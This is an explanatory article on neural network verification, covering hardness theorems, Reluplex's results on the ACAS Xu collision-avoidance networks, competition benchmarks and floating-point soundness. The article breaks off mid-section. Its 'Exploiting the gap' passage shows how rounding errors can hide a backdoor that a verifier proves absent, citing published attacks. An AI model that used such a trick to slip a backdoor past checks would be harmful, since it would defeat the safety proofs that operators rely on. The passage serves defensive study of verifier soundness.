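# Complete and partial analysis of neural networks: what an unfinished search can guarantee

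## What it means to verify a neural network, and why it is hard

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors), multiplies and adds them in successive layers with a simple nonlinear step in between, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right on a finite set of examples, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. The best-known kind of failure involves adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network gets wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) traces the rapid growth of research on neural network security to the discovery of adversarial examples.

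Neural network verification aims to supply the missing guarantee by proof. A verifier is a program that analyzes a network's weights to prove, for a whole range of inputs at once, that the outputs stay within limits set beforehand. This is hard because a full proof can take time exponential in the size of the network. Most analyses therefore stop early or approximate, and what they can guarantee depends on what they covered.

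Most of the theory concerns networks whose nonlinear step is the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is "on" when its z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the whole function is linear. Nearly all the methods use this fact, but verification is hard because n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

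### The verification problem

The problem has three ingredients: a network f, a set X of inputs, and a specification g, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It is convenient to write g as a function that is negative exactly when the output is unacceptable. In the form that Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give it, the task is to prove or disprove that

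g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture whose pixels are all within 0.01 of those in a particular photograph of a seven, and g would be the score for "seven" minus the highest score for any other digit. How meaningful the proof is depends on these choices. Meng and colleagues point out that the result is uninformative if the set is negligibly small, and that a very large set may include pictures that no longer show a seven and should get a different label.

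A method is sound if every proof and every counterexample it produces is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. "Enough time" means only a finite time, and it may be longer than anybody can wait. (Usage varies a little. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, define soundness by whether one can trust a "yes".)

An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown". It typically computes a lower bound on the minimum of g over X. If the bound is zero or more, the specification holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be well above the bound.

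That makes an incomplete verifier different from testing, though people easily confuse the two. A test runs the network at one point. A failed test gives as good a counterexample as any verifier can, since anyone can rerun the network there to check it, but a passed test shows only that the property holds at that point. A proof from an incomplete verifier covers every point of X.

A very dense grid of tests could verify a network only if combined with a limit on how fast the output can change between neighbouring grid points, known as a Lipschitz constant. That limit has to come from the weights, not the tests. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard (a term explained below) for a family of distance measures, even with a single hidden layer.

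### A network with two units

Take two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. There are two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a − b), h2 = ReLU(b − a), y = h1 + h2.

The specification is y ≤ 1.5, so g = 1.5 − y.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits layer by layer, and its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Since a and b lie in [0, 1], a − b and b − a both lie in [−1, 1]. Applying the ReLU to each gives an output in [0, 1], so the sum of the two outputs, y, lies in [0, 2], and g lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. This range includes both negative and nonnegative values, so the result is "unknown".

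The bound of 2 is valid but loose. To reach it, a − b and b − a would both have to equal 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this case out because it computes each unit's range separately, without accounting for how the units depend on each other.

We can now split the problem on the sign of a − b. Where a ≥ b, the second unit is off because b − a is at most 0, so y = a − b ≤ 1. Where a < b, the first unit is off and y = b − a ≤ 1. The two halves cover the whole square, so y ≤ 1 everywhere and the specification holds with a margin. Two units could have four on/off patterns, but these two are never both on, and they are both off only on the diagonal a = b.

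That argument used the fact that b − a is the negative of a − b to rule out the case in which both units are on. A program that split on the units without checking which combinations are possible could reach that case, compute y ≤ 2 for it, and have nothing left to split. Xu and colleagues found this problem in a wider class of fast bounding methods. Splitting on units does not make such a method complete unless it also checks that each combination of splits can occur.

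Another way to reach the same proof is to cut the inputs into smaller boxes and repeat the interval calculation in each. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoid splitting in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h1 ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (b − a + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels a and b and gives y ≤ 1.

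| Method | Pieces | Upper limit on y | Is y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on the whole square | 1 | 2 | unknown |
| Interval arithmetic, range of a halved | 2 | 1.5 | proved |
| Interval arithmetic, both ranges halved | 4 | 1 | proved |
| Split on the sign of a − b | 2 | 1 | proved |
| Straight-line limits on the whole square | 1 | 1 | proved |

An "unknown" therefore describes a method applied to a question. It is not a property of the network.

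### What the hardness theorems state

A network with two units is easy to verify. The theorems concern what happens as networks grow, and they use terms from complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

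*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) claims that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. To verify a specification, one uses its negation as the output constraint and asks, for example, whether any point in the square has y above 1.5. A "yes" means that the specification is violated, and a "no" means that it holds. Anyone can check a violation by running the network once, but nobody knows of a certificate for "no" that is always short.

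The proof encodes 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network uses one ReLU per clause to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), where q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the clause's three entries. The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these results, and the constraint requires it to equal the number of clauses. An input that meets the constraint therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause.

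The original proof, by Katz and colleagues, had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The first was that it failed to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. It required max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε, but this permits x = 0.5, where the expression is 0. Requiring the expression to equal ε would close the gap, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value. The second gap was that the proof didn't limit the size of the certificate, which could be an input with endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern as the certificate instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, a set of linear constraints that computers can solve in polynomial time. The original claim therefore holds, and the hard part is finding the right pattern. Verification takes polynomial time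 if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, but it is NP-hard in general, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The two-unit network can serve as a building block for hard problems. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, takes a graph (points joined by edges), assigns an input between 0 and 1 to each point, and places one copy of the pair h1 + h2 on each edge. The largest possible output equals the largest number of edges one can cut by dividing the points into two groups, because the output is convex in each input taken alone, so one can always move that input to 0 or to 1 without lowering the output. Finding that largest cut is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT.

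A triangle with three inputs and six units already shows the effect. It computes y = |a − b| + |b − c| + |a − c|. No division of three points into two groups cuts more than two edges, so y never exceeds 2. The straight-line limits that were exact for one pair now give 1 per edge, or 3 in total, so a check of y ≤ 2.5 returns "unknown" even though it is true.

Weng and colleagues prove that one quantity in verification is hard even to approximate. The quantity is r₀, the smallest change to an input x that moves a one-output network's output from zero or below to a positive value. They measure the change by its ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates of x. A verifier that certifies a radius r ≤ r₀ has approximation ratio r₀/r. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks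 to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof encodes another classic problem, SET-COVER, which is the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input, and raising that input towards 1 means choosing the set. The output turns positive only when the chosen sets contain every element, so the ℓ1 distance measures how many sets are chosen. The proof treats a maximum over many values as a single node, but a network made only of ReLUs needs several units to compute it. The extra units may lower the constant in front of ln n, but they don't change the logarithmic growth.

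Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor, however large, is NP-hard.

### Why a worst-case theorem does not settle a given case

All of these results show that no fast algorithm works for every network, but they leave open how long it takes to verify any particular network. Katz and colleagues note that one must expect poor worst-case performance, but report that many of the ReLUs in their experiments could be ignored or discarded. Weng and colleagues' own fast method certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact value on small networks, where the exact value was known.

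Part of the explanation is that many units are always on or always off within a limited input region. If a lies in [0.6, 1] and b in [0, 0.5], then a − b is at least 0.1, so the first unit is always on, the second is always off, and interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum. Only units that are on for some inputs in X and off for others, called unstable units, add to the number of cases.

The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. With two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line (with more inputs, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart), and these lines divide a flat surface into far fewer regions than there are combinations of on and off units.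 For 300 units, there are at most 45,151 regions, against 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. But the running time is exponential in the number of inputs, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. Deeper networks can have more regions. Froese and colleagues put the number at order n^((ℓ−1)d) for d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units. They also show that enumerating the regions is essentially the best general method, assuming 3-SAT takes exponential time.

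Soltanalian studied whether networks remain hard to verify after a little random noise is added to every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for weights between −1 and 1. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time. Under the usual assumption that they can't, the difficulty does not depend on perfectly aligned weights. This result concerns the worst-case starting network, and Soltanalian expressly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard. No theorem described here settles whether they are, so the way to find out for a particular trained network is to run a verifier on it.

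### Covering only a part

An unfinished analysis may cover only some regions of the input space, or only some on/off patterns of the units. For a language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the natural things to enumerate are output sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20, so any enumeration covers only a tiny fraction of them. An analysis may also cover only some components of the network, with the rest set to chosen values. It then describes a smaller network, and somebody has to show separately how much that network differs from the original.

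When the analysis stops, every piece is in one of three states: proved to satisfy the specification, proved to violate it, or unresolved. For example, we can check the small network against a stricter specification, y ≤ 0.5, by cutting the square into a 5 × 5 grid and applying interval arithmetic to each of the 25 boxes. In the five boxes on the diagonal and the eight next to it, y is at most 0.4, so these 13 boxes satisfy the specification. In the two corner boxes farthest from the diagonal, y is at least 0.6, so every point there violates it. The other ten boxes are unresolved because their computed ranges include values both above and below 0.5. The analysis therefore proves that 52% of the square's area is safe and 8% is not, and leaves 40% unresolved, while the true safe share is 75%.

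The result has to include the unresolved part. Counting those ten boxes as safe would give 92%, and counting them as unsafe would give 52%, so the safe share lies between the two. Finer boxes narrow this range, but computing such shares exactly is in general even harder than finding a single violation.

### Four strengths of claim

The strongest kind of claim covers every input in a region, such as y ≤ 1.5 for all a and b in [0, 1]. It needs no assumption about which inputs will occur, and it holds even if an adversary picks the worst one. An unfinished analysis can still support this kind of claim for a smaller region, such as the 13 proved boxes.

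A weaker kind of claim covers only a share of the inputs, such as "at least 52% of the square satisfies y ≤ 0.5." This is also certain, but the percentage depends on how we measure the set of inputs, here by area. If the inputs in actual use are concentrated in the two far corners, the figure is still true but doesn't help.

Random samples can support claims with a stated confidence. Suppose that 300 points, drawn independently and uniformly from the square, all pass some test. If 1% or more of the square failed it, the probability of 300 passes would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So one can claim, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of the square fails. Boetius and colleagues call methods of this type "probably sound", and prefer bounds that hold with certainty for critical applications. However, sampling needs no access to the weights, and each run takes the same effort whatever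 the specification.

Finally, a claim may be merely observed, meaning that the network passed on the points someone happened to try. Unless those points were drawn at random from a known distribution, the results support no numerical guarantee about the rest of the square. But a single failure is enough to refute a claim about all inputs. For example, the network returns y = 1 at a = 1, b = 0, which refutes "y ≤ 0.5 for all inputs".

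## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: a complete search and its limits

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to work out whether the drone should hold its course or turn. Its developers first stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained prototype neural networks of less than 3 megabytes as a possible replacement.

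A network also produces advice for situations between the table's entries, so checking the table is not enough to check the network. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for a network. They used the prototype networks as the main test of Reluplex, their complete verifier, and researchers still use these networks as a benchmark.

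### What the networks do

Seven quantities describe an encounter. The previous advice has five set values and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has nine, and each combination has its own network, which makes 45 networks. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

Each network returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and one for each of four turns (weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right). The advice is the option with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, for a total of 300 units and about 13,000 weights.

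Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 3 concerns a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and both aircraft are so fast that they would meet in less than a second. "Clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score in this situation. Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn if the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds, whatever the five inputs are. Property 8 assumes the same vertical separation, but the previous advice was "weak left" and the intruder is behind the drone, flying in nearly the same direction. The network must then repeat "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict".

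### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to decide whether a set of linear equations has a solution when each variable has a lower and an upper limit. Simplex starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may lie outside some limits, such as all zeros. It picks a variable that is outside its limits and moves it back inside, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. It repeats this step whenever a variable is outside its limits, since each adjustment can push another variable out. If a variable is too low and every variable that could raise it is already at its own limit, there is no solution.

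A ReLU is not a linear equation, so simplex can't handle it directly. Katz and colleagues avoid solving a separate linear problem for every on/off pattern by representing each unit with two variables, "in" and "out", and the rule out = max(0, in). The search may break this rule temporarily, just as simplex may break a limit. Once all the limits hold, Reluplex picks a unit whose rule is broken and changes one of its two variables so that the rule holds.

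The paper's worked example is in effect the two-unit network from the previous section with b fixed at 0. Then in1 = a, in2 = −a and y = out1 + out2. The question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 while a lies between 0 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The equations hold, but y is below 0.5.
2. Reluplex raises y to 0.5. Since y = out1 + out2, it raises out1 to 0.5 as well.
3. All the limits now hold, but the first unit breaks its rule, because in1 is 0 and out1 is 0.5. Reluplex raises in1 to 0.5.
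4. Since in1 = a and in2 = −a, a becomes 0.5 and in2 becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, as it should be for a negative input, so everything holds.

Reluplex has found the solution a = 0.5, y = 0.5 without ever having to consider the on and off cases separately.

If b can vary too, no values of a and b give y ≥ 1.5, so a search that only makes repairs may never end. Once Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into a case with in1 ≥ 0 and a case with in1 ≤ 0. This is the split on the sign of a − b from the previous section. Fixing the sign of in1 also fixes the sign of in2, so this one split makes both units linear in each case and is enough to rule out y ≥ 1.5.

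This works because Reluplex keeps tightening the limits on its variables. If the tightened limits show that a unit is always on or always off, Reluplex replaces the unit's rule with a linear equation and never needs to split on it. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the state of all the others. Reluplex also traces contradictions back to their cause. After eight nested splits, it may find a contradiction that follows from the fifth, and it can then undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

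The limit on repairs also makes the method complete, because in the worst case the search splits on every unit and simplex has a finite number of linear problems to solve.

Reluplex therefore examines only a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. To prove property 1 (described below) for 41 networks, it made 1,522,384 splits, or about 37,000 per network. Each split adds one case, so it examined about 2¹⁵ cases per network, the number of on/off patterns of 15 units.

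General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple questions about the networks, with a time limit of four hours per question. Two solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Gurobi quickly solved the questions that didn't require it to split the problem into cases, but ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

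### The results of 2017

The times below are totals over the networks that Reluplex settled.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
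| 3. Head-on encounter: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 hours |
| 5, 9, 10. One particular advice in one particular region | 3 | all proved | 39 hours |
| 6. Distant intruder: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
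| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

In total, Reluplex found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and left five questions open.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault in the network, whose output there differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were also valid, but the behaviour they revealed was acceptable because the property was stricter than safety requires. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was a turn, they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

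The five runs that timed out do not show whether the properties hold as stated. When a run stops early, some branches of the search may already be closed, and each closed branch proves that no violation exists for one combination of on/off settings. But Katz and colleagues record only "timeout", not how much of the input range the closed branches covered. A complete method that stops early is therefore no more informative than an incomplete one, unless it reports which part it left unresolved.

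Reluplex was also used to test, at five arbitrary points, whether the advice stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. For one point, it proved this in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 22 minutes for δ = 0.05 and four hours for δ = 0.1, so increasing δ tenfold made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. For another point, it found a counterexample at δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none at δ = 0.025.

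### The same benchmark in 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition between verifiers that includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. These cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Each question has a time limit of 116 seconds, which keeps the whole set within six hours. In 2017, Reluplex took almost an hour and a half on average for the questions it settled, and more than a day for some of them.

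The organisers chose the limit to fit their schedule, so the limit isn't evidence that every tool answers every question in time. The comparison also doesn't separate better algorithms from better hardware, since the tools run on cloud machines with a graphics processor or 64 processor cores. All seven tools in the competition entered this benchmark, but one, SobolBox, mainly samples the network and searches for extreme outputs near the samples. According to its own description, its "no violation" answers are "high-confidence but unsound".

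Much of the algorithmic progress has come from computing better bounds before splitting. Bounding each unit separately is fast but loose, as the triangle network in the previous section showed, while bounding groups of units jointly is tighter but slow when done for the whole network. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for only a few units, which they choose with the same rules that verifiers use to pick the next unit to split on. With this change, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more questions about small image classifiers.

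### Why five inputs help

When a network has five inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. Halving all five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, and in each box more units are always on or always off. Doing the same for every pixel in a 28-by-28 image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLU units on larger networks.

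Having few inputs also limits how many on/off patterns can occur (see the previous section). With five inputs, the 50 units of the first hidden layer can produce at most 2,369,936 of their roughly 10¹⁵ patterns. Later layers add more patterns, but most of the network's 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations never occur.

Most of the properties also cover only part of the input space. Property 3 allows the distance to vary by only 300 feet, while property 7 allows any distance up to 60,760 feet, any direction and any heading. Property 7 was one of the properties that Reluplex could not finish checking.

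The competition benchmark Relusplitter gives some evidence that units with a fixed state matter. It takes existing questions, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites the network to have more units that can switch state, while keeping the function and the property the same. Its proposers intended this to make the questions harder.

ACAS Xu also suits this kind of analysis because each input has a physical meaning and a lookup table gives the intended advice, so people can write precise specifications that cover whole regions of inputs. This is harder for image classifiers, because nobody has a formula for the set of all photographs that show a seven.

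### What the proofs leave out

Each of the ten properties concerns the advice that one of the 45 networks gives in a single situation, and none states that the aircraft will not collide. Whether following the advice over time keeps the aircraft apart depends on how they move. Katz and colleagues suggest checking this by combining their method with other researchers' analysis of the flight paths.

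A less obvious omission is rounding. The theory treats a network as a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits, and they round the result of every operation. Even the order of additions matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently.

Rounding can break properties that hold in real arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use instead of the ReLU. In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and only about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, because adding 1 to the larger number rounds the denominator up too far.

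Verifiers also make rounding errors. Answering one question about a large network can take millions of simplex steps, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, so Reluplex uses floating-point. Every 5,000 steps it measures the accumulated error, and if this exceeds 10⁻⁶ it rebuilds its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness. They proved that the algorithm is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, so their proof doesn't cover the floating-point program that produced the 130 proofs.

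### Exploiting the gap

A small example shows how much damage rounding can do. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216), y = h − 16,777,216.

In real arithmetic, y = x, so a verifier that reasons about real numbers can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.6. But above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced 2 apart, so x + 16,777,216 rounds back to 16,777,216. The running network therefore returns y = 0 for every x, which violates the proved specification wherever x is at least 0.6.

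Someone could use this to hide a backdoor. Suppose another unit computes ReLU(x − y). In real arithmetic its output is always 0, so it has no effect in the proof. In the running network its output equals x, and a large weight could let it change the final label. On hardware that adds in 64-bit precision, x − y would be close to 0, so the backdoor might work on one machine and not on another.

Researchers have carried out such attacks on verifiers that their developers call complete. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) took ordinary trained networks and searched for inputs that a complete verifier had declared safe but the network gets wrong. The natural place to look is where the two highest scores are nearly equal, because a tiny rounding error can then change which one is higher. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed their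 own network so that numerical errors made a complete verifier miss a backdoor.

These attacks show that an adversary can exploit rounding, but not how often rounding matters when nobody is trying to exploit it. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into the programming language C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. Of 208 violated properties, 206 still had a working counterexample, so rounding rarely affected these violations. The test didn't cover proofs, but Manino and colleagues write that numerical discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that network verifiers produce.

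### Planted counterexamples

The competition catches a wrong counterexample by running the network on it. A wrong proof is harder to notice because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so the mistake stays hidden unless another tool finds a counterexample.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by planting the answers in advance. In SoundnessBench, part of the 2025 competition, every question has a violation, and some are deliberately hard to find with the usual search methods. A tool that reports a proof that no violation exists for any of these questions therefore probably has a bug.

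A different approach turns the hardness proof from the previous section into a test. The test's designer generates logical formulas, half with a solution and half without, and encodes each one as a ReLU network. The encoding has to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1, which the original construction failed to do. Sälzer and Lange repaired this gap, and Manino and colleagues noticed it too. Manino and colleagues' fix requires x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which on the interval from 0 to 1 holds only at the endpoints.

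Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 96 such networks. One verifier, PeSCo, classified ten networks as safe although they contained planted violations. Another, CBMC, reported 24 violations that did not exist.

Programming mistakes, as well as rounding, can cause such errors. Between 2022 and 2023, the tool ESBMC returned more than 200 wrong "safe" verdicts on the researchers' full benchmark because its developers had implemented an unrelated algorithm incorrectly. Nobody discovered the mistake until an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

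### Safer bounds and checkable proofs

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors through outward rounding, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value always lies between them. To cover the running network as well, the verifier has to widen the bounds by the largest error that the network's own rounding could cause, for every order of operations the hardware might use. PyRAT's developers say their tool maintains floating-point soundness.

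Allowing for rounding loosens the bounds, so the verifier has to split more. If the true margin of a property is smaller than this allowance, the answer stays "unknown" however finely the verifier splits, so the tool is sound in practice but no longer complete.

Another remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues named this as a next step, along with replaying floating-point solutions in exact arithmetic. For a search like Reluplex's, the proof could list all the splits and give, for each final case, a combination of the linear constraints that yields a contradiction.

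In the two-unit network, for example, y = a − b when a ≥ b, and the limits are a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0. Adding these up gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the claim that y can be 1.5 or more. A checker can confirm this in exact arithmetic with a few additions. It also has to confirm that the two sides of each split cover all the possibilities, but it never has to search, and it doesn't matter whether the verifier that found the proof has bugs.

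A certificate has to show a contradiction in every case. At about 37,000 splits per network, a certificate for property 1 would need about 37,000 contradictions, and in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of units. The certificate also proves only what its constraints describe. If they describe a network in real arithmetic, the proof is correct for that network but does not cover the difference between it and the running program.

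### Verifying the code itself

The most direct way to close that gap is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers do this for ordinary C code and can model each floating-point operation exactly. To test these verifiers on neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They aimed to establish in advance whether each program satisfies a given property. For functions of a single input, they tried every possible 32-bit number. They designed many of the whole-network programs to have a known answer, and for some others they relied on known counterexamples or the verdicts of real-number verifiers.

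They gave eight tools 15 minutes for each program, with these results:

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

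On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. Of the definite answers, 22% were wrong. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste time but don't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. The only dangerous errors were PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" verdicts. All the researchers also work on ESBMC, which had the best record of the tools that made no errors, but they didn't modify it for the study.

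Many false alarms arise because the C standard leaves the accuracy of floating-point operations, and of mathematical functions such as the exponential, up to each implementation. CBMC therefore often assumes that such a function can return any value, or any value within a broad range, and finds "violations" that no real implementation would produce. When Manino and colleagues supplied the actual code of these functions, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25, though its correct verdicts also fell, from 371 to 354. The same code raised PeSCo's wrong verdicts from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from 0 to 17.

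Size is the bigger obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the questions about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. On 296 questions about networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 questions about networks that model physical systems. The networks in these two groups have 64 to 512 units, and each ACAS Xu network has 300.

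## Image classifiers when the verifier runs out of time

Since nobody can write down the set of all photographs that show a seven, researchers usually verify an image classifier on a small region around one picture at a time. A network is locally robust at a picture x₀ if no change of at most ε per pixel alters the label.

For a classifier with ten labels, a proof takes nine comparisons, one for each wrong label. In each comparison, the margin f(x) is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, and the verifier has to prove f(x) ≥ 0 for every picture x in the box around x₀. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

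Verifiers often run out of time even for such small boxes. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the yearly verification competition in 2025. It also won in 2024, as reported in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). The method α,β-CROWN uses shows what a run can still guarantee when it stops early.

### Two lines around each ReLU

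α,β-CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU, whose input z has a range [l, u] that crosses zero, between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line gave the exact answer for the two-unit network. It meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and is farthest from it at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The gap is 0.75 for a range of [−1, 3] but only about 0.1 for [−0.1, 3], so a unit that is almost always on adds little error.

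The program then works backwards from the output. Suppose the margin is f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). To get a lower bound on f, it replaces ReLU(z₁) with its lower line and ReLU(z₂), which has a minus sign, with its upper line. The result is linear in z₁ and z₂. These are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the program substitutes those sums and repeats the step for that layer. When it reaches the pixels, it has

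f(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in the box,

where A contains one number per pixel. The right-hand side is lowest when every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, which gives the bound A·x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

The lines depend on l and u, so the program first needs a range for every hidden unit. It gets each range by treating that unit as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Loose ranges in the early layers also make the lines in later layers loose.

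### Choosing the slopes

Every choice of α gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. In the two-unit network, y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), and the lower lines give y ≥ α₁(a − b) + α₂(b − a) = (α₁ − α₂)(a − b). Slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum.

Xu and colleagues find good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of stepwise adjustment that trains networks. They compute how the bound changes with each slope, move all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeat. The bound is valid after every step, so they can stop at any time.

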